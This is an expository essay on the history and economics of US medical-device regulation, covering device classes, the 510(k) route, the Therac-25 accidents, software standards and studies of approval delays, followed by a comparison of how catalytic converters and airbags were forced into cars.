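*The Origins of Regulations for Pharmaceutical Products and Medical Devices* (Fraser, Redberg and Melvin, 2025) describes how the US government slowly gained power over medical devices. By 1872 the Post Office could intercept a worthless medical gadget and return it to its sender marked "Fraudulent". A 1938 law let the FDA act against adulterated or mislabelled devices, but only after a firm had shipped them across state lines. It gave the agency no authority to judge whether a new device was safe or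 worked. When officials wanted to check a product before sale, they sometimes classified it as a drug, as they did with contact lenses, bone cement and pregnancy tests. In 1969 the Supreme Court accepted this classification for a disc that laboratories used to choose antibiotics.

A government study group led by Theodore Cooper, director of the National Heart and Lung Institute, then examined the problem. Cooper cited 512 deaths from heart valves and 89 from pacemakers, and conceded that nobody knew how large the overall risk was. Many of those patients would have died sooner without a device, so the counts alone do not show that valves and pacemakers did more harm than good. The group's 1970 report proposed sorting devices into three classes and reviewing the riskiest before sale.

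Congress adopted the plan in 1976, after a scandal over the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive that went on sale in 1971 without any official check. The FDA suspended sales in 1974 after reports of severe infections. Later controlled trials found no significant danger, though most investigators still thought the design slightly riskier than its rivals. The scandal helps explain when the law passed, but the law's main idea came from a report that Cooper's group had finished before the Shield went on sale.

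By then, an inventory had found about 8,000 devices from about 1,000 manufacturers. The FDA took decades to classify them all, and most stayed on sale in the meantime.

### Three classes and two routes

The 1976 law covers devices from tongue depressors to pacemakers. The figures below come from *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025), a study of what happened to devices that changed class.

| Class | Example | Main check before sale | Share of device types | Average FDA-related cost |
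|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, low risk | Tongue depressor | Usually none beyond registering the factory | 41% | No estimate |
| II, moderate risk | Infusion pump | Equivalence to a device already sold | 56% | $24 million |
| III, high risk | Pacemaker | Full premarket approval with clinical evidence | 2% | $75 million |

The two cost figures are less reliable than they look. They come from Makower, Meer and Denend's 2010 survey of 204 mostly young companies, which had an interest in showing that regulation was expensive.

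To get full premarket approval, a manufacturer must show that its device is safe and effective. The FDA helps design the clinical trial, including how many patients it needs and which outcomes it measures. For a coronary stent, a small mesh tube that holds a heart artery open, those outcomes include death, heart attack and the need for a second procedure on the same spot. The agency usually sends the company at least two rounds of questions before it decides.

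The lighter route takes its name, 510(k), from a section of the Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer picks a device already legally on the market, which the law calls a predicate, and argues that its own is "substantially equivalent". The new device must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness. Laboratory tests, sometimes with a small clinical study, are usually enough. About 94 percent of devices came to market this way in 1984.

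Congress had expected the FDA to write performance standards for Class II devices, which pose moderate risk, but the agency produced few. Comparison with an older product took their place, so a competitor's existing product became the working standard for most of these devices.

Comparisons of this kind can form a long chain. Device B reaches the market because it resembles A, then C because it resembles B, and A may be a product from before 1976 that no regulator tested. Reasonable steps can add up to a large change. If every generation of a pump raised the pressure by 5 percent, the pressure after twenty generations would be more than two and a half times the original. A careful reviewer might object well before then, but only has to judge the latest step.

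The chain also affects what engineers try to build. On the survey's figures, starting afresh costs a company about $51 million more in FDA-related expenses than adjusting an existing design, if the new design needs full approval. The company will choose the new design only if it is worth at least that much more. This can benefit patients, because small changes to a well-understood device are often safer. But in 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, concluded that the equivalence route was not enough to assure safety.

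### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), reached the US market by the equivalence route. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six people, some of whom died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed what went wrong.

The Therac-25 could treat shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a far stronger electron beam at a metal target. A turntable moved the target into the beam for X-ray treatment and out of it for electrons. The danger was that the strong beam could fire with no target in place. On the earlier Therac-20, separate hardware interlocks prevented this. AECL left them off the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

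In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, then changed it to "e" for electron. She was experienced and finished the correction within eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, and one part of the program failed to register the change. The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and the operator pressed the key to proceed. The patient should have received 180 rads. Later estimates put his dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, and he died within months. After the machine injured a second patient there in April, the operator and the hospital's physicist practised fast edits until they could reproduce the fault.

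A different error caused the last overdose, in Yakima, Washington. The program added one to a counter each time it ran through its set-up routine, and it checked the turntable only when the counter was not at zero. The counter could not go above 255, so the next addition returned it to zero. If the operator pressed a button at that moment, the program skipped the check.

The equivalence claim rested partly on AECL having based the software on code from earlier machines. The Therac-20 had the same editing fault, but its interlocks had cut off the beam, and users had noticed nothing worse than blown fuses. AECL took the years of safe treatment as evidence that the software worked, when they were evidence that the interlocks did. Comparing the two machines feature by feature made the Therac-25 look like a modest update, even though it lacked the interlocks that had made the older software safe.

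Full premarket approval might not have caught the problem either. The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients on the machine before its first accident. If a trial treated 500 patients without an overdose, it would show with 95 percent confidence only that the risk was below about 0.6 percent per patient. Clinical trials are good at measuring how often a treatment helps, but they can easily miss a fault that needs an unusual sequence of keystrokes, so somebody had to look for it in the design. AECL's safety analysis considered the computer but left out programming errors, and it gave the event "computer selects wrong energy" a probability of one in a hundred billion.

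Leveson and Turner report that the 1987 repairs included a circuit that shuts off the beam after a single dangerous pulse, regardless of what the software is doing. This restored the kind of independent protection that AECL had removed. No official body investigated the accidents, and Leveson warns in *Medical Devices* that only partial information is available about how AECL developed and managed the software. The case was also unusual because coding errors played a central role. Leveson and Turner point out that in most computer-related accidents, the program does what its designers specified, but the specification was wrong or incomplete.

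### Standards for software and risk

Device makers now generally follow two international standards that address these weaknesses. The committees that wrote them belong to the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and include members from industry. Both standards are voluntary, but the FDA recognises them, so a company can use them to support an application.

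The 2006 standard IEC 62304 covers how a company writes and maintains software. The company puts each software system in class A if a failure could not injure anyone, B if it could cause a minor injury, and C if it could kill or seriously injure. Class C software needs the most detailed design documents and tests. The company must also track changes, investigate reported problems, and review the known faults of any outside or older code whose development it cannot document. Since a 2015 revision, companies must assume when choosing the class that the software will fail, so AECL's figure of one in a hundred billion would not affect the class. But a company may assign a lower class if something outside the software, such as a hardware interlock, would prevent the harm, which gives engineers a reason to keep the interlock.

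ISO 14971 covers risk in the whole device. The manufacturer lists the hazards, estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be, and compares the result with limits it has set in advance. If a risk is too high, it should first try to make the design safer, then add safeguards, and only then rely on warnings or training. It must weigh any remaining risk against the medical benefit and revise the analysis when new evidence arrives from hospitals.

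Both are management-based standards, so neither specifies which circuit to install or how many deaths are acceptable. This flexibility lets the same standard cover a glucose meter and a surgical robot, but a company can also fill in every form and still overlook a hazard such as an operator who types quickly. It is hard to measure how many accidents the standards have prevented, since so few makers of serious devices work without them. The standards also haven't settled the argument about interlocks. Looking back after thirty years, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

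### The cost of going first

Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care and the Regulation of Medical Technology*, found that full premarket approval does not treat pioneers and followers alike, even though each new device needs its own application. Stern later published the work as *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017).

She collected 847 FDA-approved high-risk devices that companies had submitted between 1977 and 2007. They fell into 249 product codes, the FDA's narrow categories for devices with similar designs and uses. For the main analysis, which used 342 of the devices, she compared the first device in each code with the first one submitted after that pioneer was approved. She adjusted for the medical specialty, the year, the company's experience and whether the FDA had granted a faster review. Pioneers waited 7.2 months longer for approval, or 34 percent.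 Among 693 drugs, by contrast, later products in a disease group took slightly longer.

A seven-month delay matters because devices become obsolete quickly. On average, a pioneer had only 3.8 years on the market before a rival won approval. Stern estimated the cost of the delay at about 7 percent of the total cost of bringing a device to market.

Stern tested whether the delay arose because reviewers need longer to understand a new technology. She grouped 183 heart devices by what they did in the body, so that all pacemakers, for example, counted as one technology even if the FDA had spread them over several codes. Once she accounted for being first in a code, being first of a technology made no measurable difference to the wait. A device could use familiar technology and still wait longer because it was the first in a new code.

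Pioneers seem to have lacked clear instructions. The FDA published guidance on drug-coated stents in 2008, after it had already received five applications. The guidance explained what evidence companies should submit and how the agency would judge it. Across nine product codes that received such guidance, approval took about 40 percent less time afterward. This estimate is less certain than the main one because only 15 of the 64 applications came after the guidance. Part of the gain may also come from what the FDA had learned from earlier applications. Still, the result suggests that a regulator can save pioneers a good deal of time by publishing its requirements early, without relaxing them.

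The delay also seems to influence who goes first. Among companies making heart devices, those short of money made up a smaller share of pioneers than of followers, by a quarter to a half depending on the definition. Stern's data cover only approved devices, so they leave out companies that gave up during trials. She did not measure whether the longer reviews made pioneering devices safer.

### Eleven stents or thirty-nine

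*Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015, revised 2018) examines the value of the evidence that regulators demand, using data on coronary stents from 2004 to 2013. The FDA required proof that a stent was safe and effective, which usually meant a large randomised trial. In the European Union, a private notified body checked safety and basic performance, and a smaller study was often enough. The same stents went through the European system first and then the American one.

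| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Stents available, on average | 11 | 39 |
| Stents with a published trial before sale | 86% | 20% |
| Patients in those trials (median) | 1,313 | 280 |
| Total time in trials (median) | 28 months | 19 months |

Stents that reached both markets arrived in the United States an average of ten months later than in Europe, and the more advanced drug-coated ones 17 months later. European doctors used the extra choice they had. In a typical month, 49 percent of the stents they implanted were not available in the United States at the time, and 23 percent never would be.

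Grennan and Town studied monthly purchases by 416 European hospitals to find out whether doctors learned anything useful from the American trials. Some of the stents on sale in Europe were going through American trials at the time. Demand for these stents was about as uncertain as demand for the others when they entered the European market. Over the next two years, use of the stents in trials rose and became much steadier, while use of the others changed far less. European doctors were apparently learning from trials that the FDA had demanded. European sales of the CoStar stent, which had done well in small early studies, collapsed after disappointing results from its large American trial.

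Grennan and Town then built a model of how evidence reduces uncertainty. If σ is the uncertainty about a stent's quality and T is the number of months in an American-style trial, their estimates give:

σ² = 1 / (10.3 + 18.8 + 1.61T)

The first number, 10.3, reflects how much stents differ to begin with, 18.8 is the information from European testing, and 1.61 is the information each month of American trials adds. With no testing, only the 10.3 remains and σ is 0.31. European tests lower σ to 0.185, a year of American trials lowers it to 0.143, and a second year lowers it only to 0.121. Each extra month lowers σ by less than the one before, but it still keeps patients waiting and costs the company about $1.6 million.

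Given these effects, the model implies that Europe could have raised the total value of its stent market by 5 to 8 percent with trials at least six months longer. The American delay was within the model's optimal range, but that range is wide. For patients and hospitals alone, the best choice could be anywhere from 10 to 29 extra months.

The largest possible gain would come from learning after sale. If doctors could learn as much from ordinary use as from a trial, at no extra cost, companies could skip the additional trials and total value would rise by up to 19 percent. But Grennan and Town estimated that hospitals learned almost nothing from ordinary use, because nobody systematically linked each stent to what happened to the patient. Releasing products early and monitoring them afterward works only if someone tracks these outcomes.

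These results cover one product. Grennan and Town searched for an unsafe stent on the European market and found none, so their study is about how well stents work and provides little evidence about disasters. They also took the supply of inventions as given, which leaves out the ideas that companies never pursue because approval costs too much. Europe has since tightened its rules with a 2017 law that requires more clinical evidence. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review of the newer system, cites a 2026 model of how delay affects research. A patent's term starts when the company files for it, so every month of assessment uses up some of the patent's protection.

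### When devices move down a class

Rogers focuses on the inventions that Grennan and Town left out. Since 1976 the FDA has moved some device types to a lower class. Rogers studied 12 types that the agency moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, and a larger group that it moved from Class II to Class I in 1996 and 1998. The main analysis leaves out changes that companies had requested, because those companies may already have had new products waiting.

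The method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in the reclassified devices with the change in similar devices that stayed where they were:

effect = (reclassified after − reclassified before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

If patents rose by 15 a year for the reclassified devices and by 4 for the others, the estimated effect is 11 patents a year. That estimate is correct only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without reclassification. Rogers used three comparison groups and found no sign that trends had diverged before the devices were reclassified.

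In the preferred comparison, moving a device type from Class III to Class II raised patent applications by about 12 a year, from a base of 8, and submissions of new devices to the FDA by 3 a year, from a base of 1. Companies new to the industry entered a given device type about once in 14 years before the change and about once in two years afterwards. The least experienced companies increased their submissions by roughly 850 percent and the most experienced by about 50 percent, which fits Stern's finding that approval is hardest on companies that do not know what the regulator wants. Later patents also cited the new ones more often, so companies were not just filing trivial claims. Prices of the related medical procedures hardly changed.

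Soft contact lenses are Rogers's main example. The FDA announced in 1994 that it would move daily-wear lenses down to Class II, about ten years after deciding internally that it should. Much of the evidence that they were safe was in companies' confidential applications, and the agency could not use it openly. The case shows that a device can stay under strict rules for years after the regulator has stopped thinking it needs them. Extended-wear lenses stayed in Class III, which made them a natural comparison. Rogers links the reclassification to the rise of the Acuvue brand and to a lens patent worth an estimated $930 million, based on its owner's share price. One valuable patent cannot show that the reclassification caused the invention.

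Moving from Class II to Class I had smaller effects on invention. Patents rose by about 60 percent, but in the preferred comparison the increase could have been due to chance. The number of new companies filing patents rose by 72 percent. Rogers reports that procedure prices fell by 32 percent, but that estimate is on a logarithmic scale and equals a fall of about 27 percent. The fall was less than half as large when human coders, instead of a language model, matched the devices to procedures.

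### Did the looser rules hurt anyone?

Rogers concludes that severe incidents did not increase after either kind of move, and that they fell after moves to Class I. The evidence on moves from Class III to Class II is mixed. In the preferred comparison, reported hospitalisations rose by about 3 a year per device type from a base of 0.25, a statistically significant increase. The other two comparison groups gave similar but less certain increases. Some of the rise may have come from more patients using the devices, since many new models had appeared. Rogers could match only 3 of the 12 types to medical procedures, too few to correct for this, so the study does not rule out an increase in harm.

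The fall after moves to Class I has a different problem. In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, written about an earlier version of the paper, Matthew Fiedler of the Brookings Institution noted that the FDA's incident database began to include manufacturers' reports in 1996, just when many of the devices changed class. The estimated fall was 1.77 hospitalisations a year, but the reclassified devices had averaged only 0.14 a year beforehand, and their hospitalisations could not fall by more than that. Most of the estimated fall must therefore come from reports rising faster among the comparison devices. The reclassified devices may have become safer than they would otherwise have been, or the new reporting may have affected the two groups differently. Fiedler added that similar trends before 1996 are not very reassuring when both groups had so few reports.

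Rogers answers part of this criticism in the current version. Serious reports from people other than manufacturers also fell. Product recalls fell by about half, but only from around seven years after the change. These results make a real improvement more likely, but its size is still very uncertain.

Rogers's main explanation for why devices became safer when the government stopped checking them is liability. In the 1990s, FDA clearance gave many Class II devices some protection against lawsuits that Class I devices lacked. Without that protection, a company had reason to spend more on safety as long as each extra dollar saved more than a dollar in expected damages. Liability works less well for a small company, because one that owns $5 million and does $50 million of harm goes bankrupt and never pays the other $45 million.

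The data fit this explanation fairly well. Larger companies increased their safety-related patents more, and their serious incidents fell more. In 2015 the FDA moved more than 200 further device types to Class I, most of which were already open to lawsuits, and this time safety did not measurably change. So liability probably drove the earlier gains, and the equivalence check probably added little to the safety of these low-risk devices.

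Rogers also points to the maturity of the device. When a product is new, nobody knows all the ways it can fail, and testing before sale can reveal some of them. Decades later, engineers know most of its faults and have written standards to prevent them. Rogers estimates that moving a device type from Class III to Class II makes incidents more serious only until the type is about 30 years old. For a move from Class II to Class I, the estimate is about 63 years. Over 80 percent of Class III types are already more than 30 years old.

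Those ages are too rough to write into a law. The 30-year figure is based on few device types, and a language model supplied many of the dates when devices first appeared. When Rogers counts serious incidents directly, the link with age for moves to Class I could be due to chance. Fiedler also doubts that the results apply to the rest of Class III, because the devices the FDA chose to move were very different from those it kept there.

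### Why both findings can be true

Grennan and Town found that the benefits of demanding trials justified the delay, while Rogers found that lighter review led to a sharp rise in invention with no clear loss of safety. But they studied devices at different stages of development. The stents that Grennan and Town studied were still changing fast, and drug-coated ones had reached the United States only in 2003. By Rogers's estimate, they were decades too new to move to a lower regulatory class. The FDA chose the devices in Rogers's study because it already had years of evidence about them, so doctors would have learned much less from another trial.

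The studies also measure different things. Grennan and Town could not count the stents that high approval costs kept companies from developing, and Rogers could not measure what doctors would have learned if companies had run more trials. After reclassification, a device could easily gain patents while the evidence about it got worse.

Together they make a good case for testing new and dangerous devices strictly, then relaxing the rules once their faults are well known. The difficulty is deciding when to relax them. The FDA took ten years to act on contact lenses, and the companies that had already paid for full approval had little reason to press it to move faster.

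### Software that changes after clearance

A regulator that reviews a device before sale assumes that the device on the market will be the one it examined. In the medical-device study for Microsoft, Mateo Aboy and Timo Minssen describe testing before sale as a baseline that is then updated with evidence from real use. Machine learning makes those updates much more frequent. A program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans may improve every time its maker trains it on more scans, but a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission to the FDA. A company might leave a known weakness in place to avoid the paperwork.

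In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan lists the changes the company expects to make, assesses the benefits and risks of each, and describes how the company will collect data, retrain the program and test the result. The maker of the stroke program might propose to retrain it for a new brand of scanner, and promise to release the update only if the program still finds at least 90 percent of strokes in a set of scans reserved for testing. If the FDA agrees, the company can release that update without another submission. The plan does not cover an update that fails the test, or one that makes the program look for tumours as well.

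The FDA published its final guidance on plans for changes to AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. As of 2026, the plans have a firm basis in law but remain optional, and the guidance is not binding. The plans combine premarket review with a management-based standard, since the FDA judges the company's procedure in advance and the company then applies it. This saves time, but the FDA may not see the results of each test before the new version reaches patients. A plan can also cover only changes that someone anticipated.

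Congress did take one precaution against long chains of small changes. When another company claims that its product is equivalent to a device with such a plan, it must compare its product with the version the FDA originally reviewed, not one updated later under the plan.

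## Why did the catalytic converter arrive within years and the airbag take decades?

The FDA judges medical devices one at a time, but for cars the US government sets standards that every new model has to meet. Around 1970 it adopted two that were well beyond what the cars then on sale could do. One required a 90 percent cut in exhaust pollution, and the other required cars to protect people in a crash without their having to do anything, which in practice meant an airbag. General Motors (GM), Ford and Chrysler resisted both. By 1975 most new American cars had a catalytic converter, a canister in the exhaust system that turns harmful gases into harmless ones. Airbags didn't become compulsory in all new cars and light trucks until September 1998, 29 years after the government first proposed a rule.

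Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, call the catalytic converter and the airbag about as close to an ideal "natural experiment" as a historian could want. The companies, the country and the years were the same, but the results were very different. How well the comparison suits Mill's method of difference depends on what else differed between the two cases.

### Ninety percent by 1975

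The emissions standard began with a 1951 finding by A. J. Haagen-Smit of the California Institute of Technology that car exhaust was a main source of southern California's smog. By 1957 the carmakers' researchers thought catalytic converters were the most promising remedy, according to Dexter's *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (1979). But they warned readers not to expect one soon, because of problems with heat, size and the lead in petrol, which ruins a catalyst.

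California soon had reason to doubt the carmakers' estimates of what was possible. A 1963 law let the state require exhaust controls within a year of finding that practical, affordable devices existed. In March 1964 the carmakers said they could not install any before the 1967 models. In June the state approved four devices, three of them converters from outside suppliers. In August the carmakers said they could install controls on the 1966 models after all, using their own equipment. They mostly adjusted the engine's spark timing and fuel mixture, and the suppliers' converters stayed off the market.

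Congress wrote the national emission limits into the Clean Air Act of 1970 itself. Starting with the 1975 models, a car could emit at most 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, and starting in 1976, at most 0.4 grams of nitrogen oxides. The law did not require a particular device. Its chief sponsor, Senator Edmund Muskie, accepted that industries would have to do what seemed impossible. The EPA could suspend the limits for one year, but only if a company had tried in good faith to meet them and the technology was still not available. Any longer delay required a new act of Congress. Lee Iacocca, then an executive vice president of Ford, told the press that the law could do "irreparable damage to the American economy".

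Five companies asked for the extra year in 1972. The EPA was badly placed to judge their claims, because a 1969 court settlement had barred carmakers from sharing research on emissions. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* calls the result an information vacuum. A supplier, Engelhard Minerals and Chemicals, filled part of it by saying its converter had met the 1975 limits for 25,000 miles on the road. Ford, which was developing the device with Engelhard, objected that the test had used lead-free petrol and a special oil that drivers would not be able to buy. William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA, refused the extension.

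Later that year Engelhard reported a test over the full 50,000 miles the law required. Ford then objected to the test's driving pattern, although it had already signed a contract to buy up to 60 percent of its converters from Engelhard. Chrysler moved its business to another supplier. Engelhard called this punishment for contradicting Chrysler in public, while Chrysler said its reasons were economic.

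The carmakers went to court, and in February 1973 the judges ordered the EPA to hold new hearings. The agency granted the extensions that year, but it set interim limits strict enough to push most cars towards converters anyway. Ford and Chrysler asked Congress to freeze the 1974 limits instead. GM, unlike them, testified that converters were ready. It said they would save enough fuel to cover their $150 price, because engineers could tune the engine for efficiency and remove the pollutants in the exhaust system. GM had its own reasons to favor converters, since its 1974 cars had the worst mileage of any American maker's and one observer put its spending on converters at around $215 million. Honda had built an engine that met the original 1975 limits without a converter.

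In the 1975 model year, 81 percent of new cars and other light vehicles had a first-generation, "two-way" converter, according to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006). The converters also depended on a separate rule for fuel. *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* notes that in 1974 the EPA began requiring unleaded petrol in new cars that had them.

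### The third pollutant

A two-way converter burns hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide with spare oxygen. To treat nitrogen oxides, the catalyst has to remove oxygen from them instead. A "three-way" catalyst of platinum and rhodium can treat all three pollutants, but only if the engine takes in close to 14.7 parts of air for each part of fuel by weight. With slightly more air, nitrogen oxides get through, and with slightly more fuel, the other two do. To stay in that narrow range, a car needs an oxygen sensor in the exhaust and a small computer that keeps correcting the mixture.

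In early 1975 GM's vice president for environmental affairs called the three-way catalyst system "a theoretical possibility". Volvo had more reason to try it, because rising Swedish wages and a strong currency were hurting its American sales. The company worked with Engelhard and the German parts maker Bosch, and California published the test results in June 1976. Adjusted for 50,000 miles of wear, the test cars' emissions were 0.17 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, less than half the limit that American carmakers were fighting as impossible to meet. Critics replied that a four-cylinder engine with expensive fuel injection proved little about the larger engines in most American cars.

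In 1977 Congress gave the industry more time and set the nitrogen oxide limit at 1.0 gram, starting in 1981. If 0.4 grams was a 90 percent cut, cars had started at about 4 grams, so the 1.0-gram limit was a cut of only about 75 percent. Still, by the 1981 model year 69 percent of new vehicles had three-way catalysts, fuel injection or both, up from 5 percent a year earlier.

The EPA requires a company to submit test data for each family of engines before it can sell them, and both the company and the agency later test cars that people have been driving. Volkswagen eventually found a way to cheat the laboratory tests, but it is hard to hide a converter that fails early on ordinary roads.

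The converter arrived quickly mainly because of the emission standard. According to Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*, Phil Myers, president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, wrote in 1970 that buyers would not pay extra for cleaner cars. They had little reason to, since someone who pays for a converter still breathes everyone else's exhaust. The National Research Council reports that Europe required new emission controls only after they had succeeded in the American market. As an unplanned side effect of the standard, the sensor and computer that served the catalyst soon took over other jobs in the engine. Johnson's *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (2016) traces the modern car, "a computer with an engine and wheels", back to these rules.

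### The car that would not start

Airbags were a response to people not wearing seat belts. In 1970 nearly four in five American vehicles had seat belts, but only 25 to 30 percent of motorists wore them. In 1966 Congress had voted unanimously to create a federal agency, later the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to write car safety standards. Congress let the agency decide what the standards required, as long as each one was practicable and used an objective test.

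NHTSA's predecessor proposed "passive restraints" in July 1969. The 1970 version of the rule, Standard 208, required a car hitting a barrier at up to 30 miles per hour to keep a 5-foot-9-inch dummy within set injury limits, without relying on a belt that someone had to fasten. Front seats were to comply by July 1973.

Iacocca preferred the ignition interlock, which stopped a car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Mashaw and Harfst report in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* that after President Nixon met Ford executives in 1971, the agency proposed to accept the interlock as an alternative. In 1972 a federal court ruled for Chrysler that the crash test was not objective enough, which blocked airbags and automatic belts but left the interlock in place. Carmakers installed it in their 1974 models, which infuriated drivers. Congress banned interlocks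 in 1974, although supporters had estimated that they could save 10,000 lives a year. It also banned any belt buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds.

GM tried to sell airbags in the meantime. It put them in a thousand Chevrolets for a trial, ordered 100,000 sensor systems and offered airbags as an option on some models from 1974 to 1976. It sold about 10,000, even though a car with airbags did not need the hated interlock. GM gave up and joined the opposition. The Cry Wolf Project's *NHTSA's Passive Restraints (Airbags) Standards*, a collection of industry warnings, quotes GM urging the government to drop the rule, arguing that it would hold back the car market's recovery.

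Policy then changed from one administration to the next. A 1977 rule again required passive restraints but let carmakers choose the device, and they chose automatic belts that drivers could unbuckle. The Reagan administration, which had promised the industry relief from regulation, rescinded the rule, arguing that drivers would unbuckle the belts. Insurers sued. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the agency had not explained why it could not require airbags or belts that do not detach. The ruling meant that an agency could not rescind a safety rule without considering the obvious alternatives, though it did not order airbags.

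The government reinstated the standard in 1984, and in 1988 Chrysler put driver airbags in all its American-built cars. Albaum (2005) explains in *Safety Sells* that the rule would have accepted automatic belts, but buyers had changed their minds and now believed airbags were safer. Albaum, a former officer of an insurance company that campaigned for airbags, acknowledges that his history is not neutral. In 1991 Congress specifically required airbags, which turned a performance standard into a prescriptive one.

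Passenger airbags then began to kill some of the people they were supposed to protect. An airbag has to inflate in a fraction of a second, and it can hit a child or small adult who sits too close hard enough to kill them. The 1970 rule had measured safety with a dummy the size of an average man. According to Hollowell, a former NHTSA research director, the agency worked with carmakers, insurers and police to warn the public and redesign the standard. The new rule, issued in May 2000, required advanced airbags and included tests with a dummy the size of a very small woman. In 2006 the agency raised the speed of one of the tests with this dummy from 30 to 35 miles per hour.

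Carmakers were already worried in the 1970s about people sitting too close to the airbag, and this was one reason GM and Ford dropped their airbag options. With so few airbags on the road for the next decade, engineers had little chance to learn from real crashes, which is a reason to doubt that the long delay was wise.

### What differed?

| Question | Exhaust emissions | Airbags |
|---|---|---|
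| What triggered the standard? | Research on smog | Seat belts that few people wore |
| Who wrote it? | Congress, with limits and dates in the law | A safety agency, under general instructions from Congress |
| What form did it take? | Performance standard, technology-forcing | The same, until Congress named the airbag in 1991 |
| Who checked compliance? | The EPA, before sale and in use | Carmakers certified their own cars, and the agency could order recalls |
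| What did it do to the technology? | Two-way converters in 1975, three-way by 1981, then engine computers | A few airbags in the 1970s, wide use from the late 1980s, redesign after 2000 |
| What did it do to safety? | Three-way systems remove over 90% of each pollutant | About 2,500 lives saved in 2002, by NHTSA's estimate, but early bags killed some children and small adults |

Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, argue that politics and the regulatory process explain the gap, rather than cost or complexity. Part of their argument, as Lee and colleagues summarise it, is that the EPA's deadlines were more credible than NHTSA's. The EPA could not grant a long delay without Congress, so carmakers had to plan to meet its limits. NHTSA could postpone its own rule, so carmakers had more to gain from lobbying the agency than from engineering work.

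Cost does not seem to explain why the converter came first. The EPA later put the cost of a 90 percent cut in emissions at $746 per car, while NHTSA put the cost of two front airbags at about $397. The comparison is rough, because the figures come from different years and the airbag figure is for mass-produced bags in 2001.

Technical complexity is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Gerard and Lave treat both technologies as ready in time, since carmakers introduced airbags by 1973 and converters by 1975. Lee and colleagues object that putting a device in some cars does not show that it is ready for all of them, especially when carmakers and suppliers have to develop it together. The emissions law offers a test because it set limits for three pollutants, with the same agency, the same companies and nearly the same deadline. Carmakers had a workable catalyst for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide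 in 1975. Controlling nitrogen oxides also required a sensor and a computer, and the final limit came in 1981 and was much weaker than Congress had planned. Politics contributed to the delay and the weaker limit, but the technically harder problem did take longer under the same process.

Heavy-truck brakes provide a test in the other direction. NHTSA's 1970s standard for stopping distances effectively required antilock systems. In 1978 a federal court ruled that the agency first needed better evidence that the systems were reliable in use. One American manufacturer's output fell from about 180,000 units a year to about 500 by 1984. Manufacturers in Europe and Australia kept making them, and by 1991 Europe had 1.5 million units on the road. NHTSA used that experience to justify a new American standard in 1995. The technology was similar on both sides of the Atlantic, so Gerard and Lave's explanation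 fits this case well.

Legal deadlines are part of the same explanation, but the dates themselves mattered less than they seem to have. The EPA or Congress moved the emission deadlines in 1973, 1974, 1975 and 1977, but each time they left interim limits in force, and the limits for 1975 already favoured a converter. When NHTSA's rule was delayed, carmakers had no weaker airbag requirement to meet in the meantime.

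Suppliers also mattered. Engelhard wanted to sell catalysts, so it had a strong reason to prove its own customers wrong in public. But most early airbag suppliers left the market during the delays. It is hard to tell how much weak suppliers contributed to the delays, because the delays may also have weakened the suppliers. Engelhard might have left too if Congress had kept removing its market.

Visibility is a plausible rival explanation, but it worked largely through the political process that Gerard and Lave describe. Drivers hardly noticed the converter but could not ignore the interlock, which had entered the rule as an alternative to airbags. The airbag itself stays out of sight until a crash. The public was angry about the interlock, and that anger affected airbags through Congress, which in 1974 gave itself a veto over future passive-restraint rules.

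Airbags also had a cheap alternative in the seat belt. Opponents of the airbag rule had a good argument that the government should instead make people wear the belts they already had. The converter had an alternative too, Honda's clean engine, but it weakened the carmakers' case because it showed that they could meet the emissions limits.

That leaves at least five differences: who set the deadline, how hard the engineering was, how strong the suppliers were, what the public noticed, and whether a cheaper alternative existed. Any one or combination of these five could explain a single contrast, which makes 31 possible explanations. The nitrogen oxides and truck brake cases make some explanations more likely than others, but they do not show how much each cause contributed. Comparing the converter with the airbag is more useful for refuting general claims. The converter arrived despite industry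 opposition, so opposition alone is not enough to stop a technology-forcing standard. The airbag rule was also a technology-forcing performance standard, and the airbag still took decades, so adopting such a standard is not enough to ensure quick success.

Patent data suggest that the airbag rule had some effect even when hardly anyone could buy an airbag. Lee and colleagues counted 2,108 patents on emission control and 6,357 on car safety from 1968 to 1998. Airbag patents rose with the cost of complying with safety standards, while seat-belt patents did not, so the rule may have kept engineers working on airbags. For emissions, the cost of compliance had no measurable effect on patenting, but patenting was unusually high in the 1970s and 1990s, when the limits were tightening, and fell in the 1980s, when they were not. It also tended to peak a few years before a deadline.

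### From forcing to following

NHTSA's setbacks went well beyond airbags. Mashaw and Harfst found that the agency lost six of the ten court cases over its rules between 1968 and 1978. The courts wanted evidence from real use that a new technology was practicable, which NHTSA could not provide for a technology it was still trying to force into use.

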